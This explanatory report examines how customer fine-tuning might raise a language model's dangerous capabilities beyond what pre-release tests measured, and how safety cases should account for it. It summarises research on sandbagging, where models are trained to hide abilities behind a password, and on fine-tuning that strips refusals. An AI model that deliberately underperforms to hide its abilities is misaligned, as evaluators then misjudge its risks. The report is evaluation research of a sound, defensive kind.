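# Can customer fine-tuning raise a model's dangerous capabilities, and how should safety cases allow for it?

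## What is customer fine-tuning, and why does it matter to a safety case?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, let customers fine-tune a general-purpose model to suit a particular trade. Customers do this after the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities and decided to release it. The developer's evidence therefore comes from a different model than the one the customer runs, and it is an open question how much the two models' abilities can differ.

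A customer who fine-tunes a model starts with one that was expensive to train. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run of gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI published in August 2025, used trillions of tokens (fragments of words) and 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. In a later stage, called post-training, OpenAI trained the model to reason through problems, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse requests that the developer's policies forbid, such as requests for illicit advice. Fine-tuning begins after post-training, so the customer doesn't have to repeat any of this work.

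In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the customer supplies example requests paired with good replies, and training makes the model more likely to give replies of that kind.

In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the model tries tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behaviour that scored high. The customer therefore needs tasks and a way to score the attempts, but doesn't need worked answers.

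A security firm whose clients pay it to break into their networks and report the weaknesses could fine-tune a model on its large store of past engagements, which record what each network looked like, what the staff tried, and what they found. For SFT, it could pair descriptions of old networks with the reports its staff wrote about them. For RFT, it could turn old engagements into practice exercises and reward the model for finding the weakness the staff had found. The firm's purpose is lawful and useful, but it would be training the model in a skill that criminals also use to break into networks.

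The firm could do this through a fine-tuning API, a service that trains a private version of a model for a customer without giving them the weights (the model's numerical parameters). The developer keeps the trained version on its own machines and can watch how the firm uses it or cut off access. The firm could instead download an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain because the developer has published its weights. The developer then can't see how the firm retrains or uses the model.

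### What the developer tests

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's life: research in sealed-off environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outside people and organisations. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Customer fine-tuning happens after the last of these reviews.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for judging dangerous capabilities. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Before running each automated test, staff set a score that would suggest the model has reached a dangerous level. The results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, for example by outside experts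 or in a laboratory. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the panel's recommendation.

A model's score depends a good deal on how hard testers try. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or light training. OpenAI aims to match the high end of what an attacker could manage, so its testers use the strongest settings, the best supporting software they have, and a helpful-only model, which is a version trained so that it almost never refuses on safety grounds. This lets them measure what the model can do without its safeguards. OpenAI still regards a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

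### Thresholds and the inability argument

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, for each domain it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could introduce new pathways without precedent. Anthropic uses a comparable pair, CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons. The table shortens OpenAI's definitions for biology and cyber operations. Its Anthropic entries are based on Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which collected descriptions of attackers from the safety policies of twelve developers.

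| Company and domain | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help |
| OpenAI, cyber operations | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
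| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: known weapons; the attackers are people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | CB-2: new weapons; the attackers are, for example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing |

OpenAI wrote these two definitions itself and can change them. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had begun to redraft the framework that contains them.

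A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes from them a definition that ends with "for a given application in a given operating environment". AI developers are still some way from that standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. Even so, a company's reasoning for releasing a model can have the form of a safety case, and can fail in the same places.

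The simplest such reasoning is the inability argument, the part of a safety case meant to show that the model cannot do the harmful task even if it tries. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had relied on this reasoning until then. It had been confident that its models were safe to deploy because even the most advanced of them, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, typically by showing that a system crosses none of a set of capability thresholds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) offered a worked template for the cyber version.

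The argument has three premises: serious harm of a given kind requires at least a certain level of ability, the model scored below that level, and the tests were good enough to bring out the ability if the model had it. The argument is attractive because it does not depend on good behaviour. If the model cannot help a novice make a known pathogen, it does not matter who the customer is or whether the filters work.

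The last premise is the weak one. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang quotes him alongside Anthropic, which had warned the same month that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Taken literally, Krueger's point would defeat every inability argument. A more moderate reading is that such an argument is only as strong as the elicitation behind it, and needs some margin between the model's score and the threshold.

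An inability argument also stops working once a model becomes capable enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* anticipated that a model that crosses a threshold would need a safety case based on something other than inability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, has since identified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't use an inability argument about cyber operations for Astra. Such an argument may still be available for a weaker model, for the same model in biology, or for a model that has reached High but whose developer claims that it stops short of Critical. Each of these arguments depends on the model being below a particular threshold,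 and further training could push it over.

### The gap between the tested model and the customer's model

Call the tested model M and the customer's training T. The tests concern M. The security firm runs M + T.

Write c(M) for the best performance that strong elicitation can get out of M on some dangerous task, and H for the threshold. The tests support the claim that c(M) < H. But a safety case for a fine-tuning service needs more than that: it needs c(M + T) < H for every course of training T that a customer could carry out. To get from the tests to that conclusion, one has to add a premise about the gain from training:

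c(M + T) − c(M) < H − c(M)

In words, no customer's training raises the model's ability by as much as the margin that the tests left. A model that scored far below the threshold can absorb a large gain. For one that scored just below it, a modest gain is enough to make the conclusion false. Real capability is not a single number, and OpenAI's panel weighs all the evidence together instead of reading off a score, but any inability argument about a fine-tuned model needs some version of this premise. (How to estimate the worst fine-tuned version is a problem of its own.)

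OpenAI's framework touches on the gap in three places. It gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do before a company releases a model's weights. For models that stay on OpenAI's servers, it lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can make an existing capabilities report out of date and so bring the model back for review. A footnote adds that models OpenAI itself fine-tunes, distils (trains to imitate a larger model) or compresses from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The footnote does not mention customers' fine-tuned models, but it shows that a company is likely to presume a little extra training leaves a model on the same side of the threshold. That is surely right for many purposes. Training a model to write in a bank's house style, for example,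 does not make it better at virology. The security firm is a harder case, because it trains the model for something close to what the threshold measures.

The best-known hazard of fine-tuning is that it can weaken a model's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) cites earlier research showing that this can happen even when the training data are harmless. This matters less for an inability argument than one might expect, because the testers already used a version of the model that hardly ever refused. A customer who removes the refusals therefore ends up with roughly the model the testers started with.

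Customer fine-tuning matters much more once a model has crossed a threshold and its developer must rely on safeguards. OpenAI lists the kinds of claim that could then support a release: that the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to bypass those refusals, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals directly undermines the first claim.

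So the inability argument depends on whether customer training can also add skill. If training only makes the firm's model less likely to refuse, c is unchanged and the old evidence still applies. If the model instead learns to find weaknesses that M could not find under any prompting, c has gone up, and tests on M no longer describe the model the firm is running. OpenAI distinguishes the two effects in its account of gpt-oss, which warned that attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals "or directly optimize for harm", and that malicious parties might enhance harmful capabilities by modifying an open model. Capability uplift is the rise in task performance that remains after subtracting the effect of removed refusals. Measuring it takes some care, since a model that refuses half the questions in a test will score badly even if it is able to answer them.

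### Who does the training

How much uplift a safety case must allow for depends on who trains the model, what data they use and who monitors them. Developers' policies offer little guidance on this. Of the twelve that Zhang surveyed, four don't explicitly describe attackers, and the rest describe them mostly by their education or resources. Magic, an AI coding company, is unusually specific. It describes a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Of the descriptions that Zhang reproduces, only the one from G42, an Emirati technology group, mentions fine-tuning.

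A malicious customer, who buys fine-tuning to do harm, might open an account in the name of an invented security firm and upload whatever material they have collected. The developer has several chances to stop them, because the data, the training and the finished model are all on its systems. The service also limits what the customer can do and at what scale. An inability argument for a fine-tuning API therefore has to cover the most that a determined customer could achieve within those limits, including one who disguises their purpose.

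The risk from honest customers is easier to overlook. Our security firm is what it claims to be, and a check on its identity or intentions would find nothing wrong. But a dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen password could later misuse the model the firm has built, without knowing anything about training models or much about hacking. That person may also end up with a better tool than a malicious customer could have made, since the firm has years of records to train on that an outsider lacks. The developer can still monitor the model, which runs on its servers, but misuse will be hard to spot because it will look much like the firm's everyday work of attacking networks. A safety case should therefore consider the most capable specialised models that honest customers can make, as well as what malicious customers can train.

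Someone who holds open weights faces no such limits. Zhang points out that once a developer has published the weights, it can neither withdraw the model nor monitor its use, and anyone can copy, alter and redistribute it. The safeguards that a company runs around a model on its own servers do not apply to downloaded copies. The safety case therefore rests almost entirely on the inability argument, which must hold for years because people can apply newer training methods and cheaper computing to the same weights. OpenAI therefore tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that it had deliberately fine-tuned for biology and for cyber operations, as well as the model it meant to release.

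The same firm can also move between these positions. If it trains an open-weight model on its own computers and a thief copies the file, the thief has open weights already trained on the firm's experience, and no developer can switch the model off.

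## How can a gain in skill be told apart from a removed refusal?

A fine-tuned model can score higher on a test of dangerous skill because it no longer refuses the questions, because training brought out an ability it already had, or because it learned to do something new. One training run can do all three, and the final score doesn't show how much each contributed. To separate them, testers also have to score intermediate versions of the model.

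A hypothetical test has 1,000 questions on a dangerous subject. The released model gets only 10% right, mostly because it refuses to answer. Testers then try a helpful-only version, give it better prompts and tools, and finally train it on material from the subject.

| Version tested | Score | Gain over the row above | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 10% | | |
| Helpful-only version, same prompts and tools | 40% | 30 points | Refusals removed |
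| Helpful-only version, better prompts and tools | 48% | 8 points | Existing ability elicited |
| The same, after training on the subject | 55% | 7 points | Training |

Of the 45 points gained, 30 come from removing refusals, 8 from elicitation and 7 from training. Capability uplift counts the last two, so it is 15 points. But a developer whose pre-release tests had already reached 48% needs to allow for only 7 more points, because c(M), the best score that strong elicitation can get from the model before fine-tuning, already includes the 8 from elicitation. A developer who stopped testing at 40% would have overestimated its safety margin by those 8 points.

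The 7 points may still include some existing ability that the prompts failed to bring out, so they are best read as an upper estimate of new skill. The split also depends on the order of the steps. If the released model refuses three-quarters of both the easy and the hard questions, better tools would raise its score only from 10% to 12%. The same tools add 8 points once the refusals are gone, so testers should remove refusals first.

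### The controls

The helpful-only version is the most important control. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made one for OpenAI's gpt-oss study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and reported its results separately, which let them trace most of the improvement in biology to removed refusals and web browsing. Their anti-refusal training brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general ability. But Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that anti-refusal training made their models markedly worse at most tasks. If the baseline is damaged, later training may repair the damage, and testers would then count the repair as new skill.

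The trained and untrained models also need the same prompts and tools. If only the trained model has a web browser, any gain from the browser will look like an effect of training.

The untrained model should get many attempts at each task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, its pass@50 is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A trained model that succeeds 64% of the time on its first attempt is far more reliable than the untrained model, but it may not solve anything the untrained model couldn't solve in fifty attempts. Comparing it with repeated attempts by the untrained model is especially important for reinforcement fine-tuning, which reinforces the model's own successes. This control is useless for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses often enough will eventually get every answer right.

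Testing on held-out tasks, which the model has not seen in training, guards against mistaking memorisation for skill. Taylor and colleagues, for example, trained models on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most then won nearly every game against an opponent that always played the same way. A model could therefore win by repeating the moves it had seen. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem in their cyber work by training on easier capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are security exercises solved by recovering a hidden string, and keeping the professional-level ones for the final test. They used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training. Using the final test for this would have inflated the result.

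Test answers can also leak. A model with web access may find published solutions, so Wallace and colleagues blocked sites that contained them and pages that showed a challenge's hidden string. A customer's data can contain answers too. If the security firm's records included public exercises that its staff had practised on, a model trained on those records would do well on a test that reused the exercises.

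Another useful control is to train a second copy of the model on unrelated material. Taylor and colleagues did something close to this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. One programming example raised its score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points, the same amount as an example from those tasks. The gain from the programming example can hardly have come from new knowledge of the subject.

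Finally, the test has to be large enough to detect the gain. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a rise of 7 points is unlikely to be chance. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 points, and the same rise could easily be chance.

### When the output makes no sense

All of these controls assume that the scores measure what they appear to measure. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show how this assumption can fail. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models on harmless datasets, then asked them harmful questions and had an automated classifier, Llama Guard, judge the replies.

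After training on ARC, a dataset of school science questions with single-letter answers, the model Qwen-3-4B was better at school science, but the share of its replies to harmful questions that the classifier Llama Guard flagged as unsafe rose from 27% to 49%. When the researchers read the replies, they found that many were single letters, which couldn't help anyone do harm. The model had lost the ability to write a sensible reply, and Llama Guard had misclassified the results as unsafe. The flag rate alone would have wrongly suggested that the training had weakened the model's refusals.

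Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and high values are a sign of incoherent writing. Reading a sample of the replies is also sensible. The researchers also suggest putting safety questions into the format the model was trained on. This matters for skill tests too, because a model trained to answer in single letters could fail a written test of a skill it has.

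Format can also make a model look less capable before training than it is. The smallest model in the study, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 42% on a set of yes-or-no questions before training and 87% after; random guessing would score 50%. Some of that rise probably came from learning to answer in the format the marking software expected, and the researchers acknowledge that format differences may have led them to underestimate some models. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) treats learning the format as a brief early effect, distinct from learning the skill.

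### Performance gap recovered

Seven points is a small gain if a better model would score 95%, and a large one if it would score 57%. Performance gap recovered (PGR) puts the gain on a scale:

PGR = (fine-tuned score − base score) / (stronger model's score − base score)

Suppose a stronger model scores 76% on the invented test. If the base is the untrained model with refusals removed and the better prompts and tools added, PGR is (55 − 48) / (76 − 48), or 25%. If the base is the released model, PGR is (55 − 10) / (76 − 10), or 68%. The training is the same in both cases, but the second figure also includes the gains from removing refusals and from using better prompts and tools. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the base model.

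Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced PGR to measure how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes. They set the top of the scale at the performance of the same strong model trained on correct answers. When a different model sets the top, as in the formula above, PGR shows how far the fine-tuned model has caught up with it, but not whether it did so through elicitation or learning. PGR also isn't tied to a capability threshold, so a model that recovers 90% of the gap to a harmless model may be less dangerous than one that recovers 10% of the gap to a very dangerous model.

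Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers to language tasks from a model at the level of GPT-2, a much older system. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model, typically recovering about half of the performance gap between the two. The researchers' explanation is that flawed examples were enough to bring out what GPT-4 already knew. A customer's fine-tuned model could therefore become more skilled than the examples used to train it.

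### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

With an ordinary model, testers never know how much ability their prompts have missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding an ability of known size. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password measured the hidden ability, which they then tried to recover through further training without the password.

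In programming and mathematics, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Examples from one subject often unlocked performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

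The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, using only a score for each attempt and no worked examples. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in criticising code. It was less successful in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, later turned the idea into a contest. One team hid abilities in two of five models, and another team tried to identify the two. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the hidden ability in both. But training raised the models' scores by more than the password did. On a set of CTF challenges, one model gained about 35 points from training and only 13 from the password. Training also raised the score of a model with nothing hidden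 by 10 points on graduate-level science questions. So even when researchers had hidden the ability themselves, they could not attribute the whole gain to its recovery.

The contest also exposed a weakness in the helpful-only baseline. Taylor and colleagues cite Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) among those who had restored hidden abilities by training models not to refuse. In the contest, this approach cut refusals almost to zero but did not restore the hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests. A model that never refuses can therefore still perform below its real ability, and testers who treat its score as its upper limit will underestimate it.

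These experiments probably make recovery look easier than it would be in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at the tasks before locking them, and they note that abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

Still, the amount of training helps to tell the two apart. If a handful of examples produces a large gain on varied held-out tasks, the model very likely had the ability already. A slow gain is harder to interpret, because the gain on MMLU took hundreds of examples even though the researchers knew that the model already had the ability.

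Donoway and colleagues have proposed a way to make this clue precise. Just before the model trains on each example, record its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the correct answer. Then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ (loss before training on example i − final average loss on new examples)

The excess description length (EDL) estimates how much generally useful information the model took from the training data. A developer can calculate it from ordinary training records and a test set. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information, often from one example, can unlock much of its best performance. It also finds that eliciting an ability produces a different EDL pattern from teaching one.

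### When the difference matters

There is no sharp line between elicited and acquired skill. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, count a behaviour as already accessible if the model can produce it within a given budget of attempts, search and computing. A skill that appears once in a thousand attempts therefore counts as existing for someone who can make a thousand attempts, but as new for someone who can make only one. Knowledge also comes in degrees. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that a model learned to match medical terms to their codes sooner when it already had partial knowledge of the pairs.

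A safety case can often ignore whether fine-tuning added skill or removed a refusal. If the capability threshold on the invented test is 60%, the model trained to 55% is below it either way. If the threshold is 50%, that model is above it, even though most of its ability was present before training.

Suppose instead that the threshold is 45%. The model had already crossed it before fine-tuning, with better prompts and tools, so the developer's original finding was wrong if its testers had stopped at 40%. Customers may be able to reach the same ability without fine-tuning. The developer then has to reconsider the model's release, because restricting fine-tuning will not be enough.

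The distinction also affects who could raise a model's capabilities to a dangerous level. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to elicit an ability the model already has, because this can take very little data and computing. Teaching the model a new ability requires the information it lacks, which is a higher and more predictable barrier.

For the same reason, screening customers' training data works better against new skills than against existing ones. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, one of the locked models gained 17 points on CTF challenges after training on a single answer to a science question. A filter for hacking material would have let that example through.

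The hardest case is when a developer has tested one fine-tuning run and wants to rule out danger from a larger one. If the first run only elicited existing ability, more examples of the same kind should soon stop helping, but if it taught the model something new, the score may keep rising as the data grow. For the security firm, a few well-chosen reports should produce nearly all the gain if the model already had the ability, whereas each additional year of records could make it better at breaking into networks if it is still learning.

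## What can a customer train today, and at what cost?

The security firm could not have signed up with OpenAI in November 2026 and begun training a model, because the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. On 2 July it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

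Customers can keep using the models they have trained only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, so a model trained on the last permitted day will run for little more than a week unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity.

A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* pointed out that OpenAI already offered only GPT-4.1 models for SFT and only o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025, for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026. It still listed a price for training o4-mini in August, but by late November it had removed the price and no longer listed o4-mini among upcoming shutdowns. The shutdown therefore seems to have gone ahead, leaving OpenAI with no public reinforcement fine-tuning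 service.

OpenAI reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on the platform by April 2024. No developer could run a full set of dangerous-capability tests on that many models.

OpenAI also sells its own specialised models. Its November price list includes GPT-6-Cyber and a life-science model, GPT-6-Rosalind, both for customers in its trusted-access programmes. GPT-6-Cyber costs twice as much to use as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, and GPT-6-Rosalind costs 1.5 times as much. Developers can make a safety case more easily for their own specialised models than for those customers train, because they can test the exact model they sell.

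### Who still sells training

Microsoft sells training of some of the same OpenAI models through Foundry, its AI cloud platform. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. It listed o4-mini for RFT.

Fine-tuned models can also stay available longer on Foundry. davevoutila (2026), a Microsoft employee, wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that Foundry would run customers' fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models for a year after it stopped training new ones. OpenAI's withdrawal therefore does not end the use of customers' fine-tuned versions of its models.

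The newest OpenAI model that customers can train appears to be GPT-5, released in August 2025. On 30 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that RFT of GPT-5 had reached "gated" general availability, meaning that it is fully supported but open only to customers Microsoft admits. Microsoft has also advertised a form of RFT in which GPT-5 learns to use a customer's own tools while it reasons. This would suit the security firm, whose staff spend much of their time running tools against a network and interpreting the results.

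Google and Anthropic also allow some customer training. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl wrote that large customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through the cloud service Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

Amazon's researchers have treated tests of one model as evidence about a customised version. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) reported benchmarks, expert attacks and a study with nearly 800 participants. They concluded that the model was below Amazon's thresholds for weapons and for cyber operations. They called the results "indicative" also of the custom version that runs Nova Act, a product that automates work in user interfaces. This assumes that customisation adds little dangerous skill. The assumption may well be right for Nova Act, but they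 reported no measurements to support it, and no separate tests of that version or of any version trained by a customer.

Open-weight models are much easier for customers to train. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, runs a service called Tinker, which supplies the hardware and leaves the customer to design the training. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker became generally available on 12 December 2025. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed models ranging from Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, to Kimi-K3.1-Pro, with 2.8 trillion. Sacra's *Thinking Machines* reports that customers can download saved copies of their trained models. Tinker works like a fine-tuning API during training, but a customer who downloads the trained model can then run it where no developer can monitor it.

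Tinker and Foundry both use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Together AI, another training service, offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

The table gives the terms for selected models. The OpenAI and Tinker prices are from November 2026, except o4-mini's, and the Foundry entries are from May.

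| Seller and model | Method | Data limits | Training price | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | SFT | – | $25 and $5 per million tokens | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| OpenAI, o4-mini (apparently ended) | RFT | 50,000 examples, after automated screening | $100 an hour | At launch, verified organisations; from May 2026, existing customers |
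| Foundry, GPT-4.1 family | SFT, DPO | At least 10 examples; files under 512 MB | Training fee, plus an hourly fee for hosting the result | Azure customers |
| Foundry, GPT-5 | RFT | – | – | Customers whom Microsoft admits |
| Foundry, gpt-oss-20b, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-32B and Ministral-3B | SFT | At least 10 examples; files under 512 MB | – | Azure customers (public preview) |
| Tinker, gpt-oss-120b | Customer's choice | 32,000 tokens per example | $0.74 per million tokens | General public |
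| Tinker, Inkling (Thinking Machines' own model) | Customer's choice | 64,000 tokens per example | $5.61 per million tokens | General public |
| Tinker, Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Customer's choice | 256,000 tokens per example | $32 per million tokens | General public |

The limits on data are loose. A 512 MB file of English text holds nearly 130 million tokens, at about four characters a token, and most specialist firms could not fill one with good examples. Microsoft also lets customers fine-tune an OpenAI model they have already fine-tuned, so a customer with more data can train in several rounds.

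### The computing behind a training job

A common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per active parameter. N includes only active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

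Suppose the security firm has records of 2,000 past engagements, averaging 50,000 tokens each. That makes 100 million tokens. If it trains a model with 49 billion active parameters on all of them once, the job takes

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the firm's job in about 20 hours. A large pre-training run might take 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the firm's job is between one and two millionths as large. The ratio is similar for gpt-oss-120b. It has about 5 billion active parameters, so training it on the firm's data would take about two H100-hours, while OpenAI used 2.1 million for the original training.

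Twenty hours on one chip measures the total computation, but using a single chip would be impractical because Inkling's 975 billion total parameters, at two bytes each, would fill the memory of about 25 H100s. With 32 chips working perfectly together, the job would take about 40 minutes. LoRA also cuts the arithmetic by up to about a third, because it doesn't calculate changes to the original weights.

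Assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the 20 hours cost about $60. Real services charge more. At Tinker's prices, training on the firm's 100 million tokens would cost $74 with gpt-oss-120b, $561 with Inkling and $3,200 with Kimi-K3.1-Pro. OpenAI would charge an existing customer $2,500 to train GPT-4.1 on the same tokens. Tinker's charge for Inkling is about ten times the cost of the raw arithmetic at the assumed rent. Some of the difference is presumably profit, and some reflects the difficulty of keeping many chips busy at once.

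A customer will seldom get the best result from a single run. Training on the same data three times triples the cost, as does trying three settings. Even so, ten full runs on Inkling would cost less than $6,000, so compute costs will rarely stop a business from fine-tuning on examples it already has.

Writing new examples is much more expensive. Microsoft recommends starting with 50 well-crafted examples and says that hundreds or thousands work better. If an expert who charges $100 an hour spends an hour on each of 1,000 examples, the bill is $100,000. The security firm has already paid its staff to do this work.

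### Why reinforcement training costs more

RFT costs more than SFT because the model has to generate its own attempts, usually several per task so that the grader can separate better ones from worse.

Suppose the firm turns 1,000 old engagements into exercises. For SFT, each exercise has one worked answer of 20,000 tokens, or 20 million tokens in all. One pass over them with gpt-oss-120b on Tinker costs about $15. For RFT, the model makes 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens at each exercise, or 320 million tokens in all. The firm pays $0.84 per million tokens to generate the attempts and $0.74 per million to train on them, so one pass costs about $505, or 34 times as much as SFT. With Kimi-K3.1-Pro, at $25 per million tokens for generation and $32 for training, the same pass would cost about $18,000.

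Generating a token with gpt-oss-120b costs more than training on one, even though generation takes only about a third as much arithmetic. During training, a model can process a whole finished text at once, but it has to generate new text one token at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently.

Running the exercises also costs money. Each attempt at a hacking exercise needs at least one isolated computer for the model to work on. OpenAI charges 12 cents for 20 minutes on a small one with 4 GB of memory. At that rate, 16,000 attempts of 20 minutes would cost $1,920, almost four times what the firm would pay Tinker. A realistic exercise might need a network of machines. In biology, grading an attempt might require a laboratory experiment, which could cost far more and take days.

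OpenAI charged for RFT by time because the work depends on how long the attempts and grading take. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* put the price at $100 per hour of core training. VentureBeat reported that this covered the attempts, grading, model updates and validation, but that using another OpenAI model as the grader cost extra. Customers who shared their training data with OpenAI got a 50% discount.

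A customer can still begin cheaply. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* suggested trying several dozen to a few hundred examples before investing in more, and Microsoft (2026) recommends starting with 10 to 100. But the OpenAI guide also warned that RFT cannot help with a task the model never succeeds at, so a larger budget does not guarantee a result.

### Three budgets

Three budgets are useful for judging what different customers could do: small (tens of dollars), medium (tens of thousands of dollars) and large (millions of dollars). The table shows what $50, $50,000 and $5 million would each buy on Tinker, at November 2026 prices, if the customer spent all of it on training. It assumes that each RFT attempt is 20,000 tokens long. The price includes generating the attempt and training on it, but not the computers or graders.

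| Budget | SFT, gpt-oss-120b | SFT, Kimi-K3.1-Pro | RFT, gpt-oss-120b | RFT, Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ($50) | 68 million tokens | 1.6 million tokens | 1,600 attempts | 44 attempts |
| Medium ($50,000) | 68 billion tokens | 1.6 billion tokens | 1.6 million attempts | 44,000 attempts |
| Large ($5 million) | 6.8 trillion tokens | 160 billion tokens | 160 million attempts | 4.4 million attempts |

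The small budget is enough for ordinary SFT. It would pay to train gpt-oss-120b on most of the firm's 100 million tokens, or a much larger model on a few thousand examples. It covers only a brief trial of RFT.

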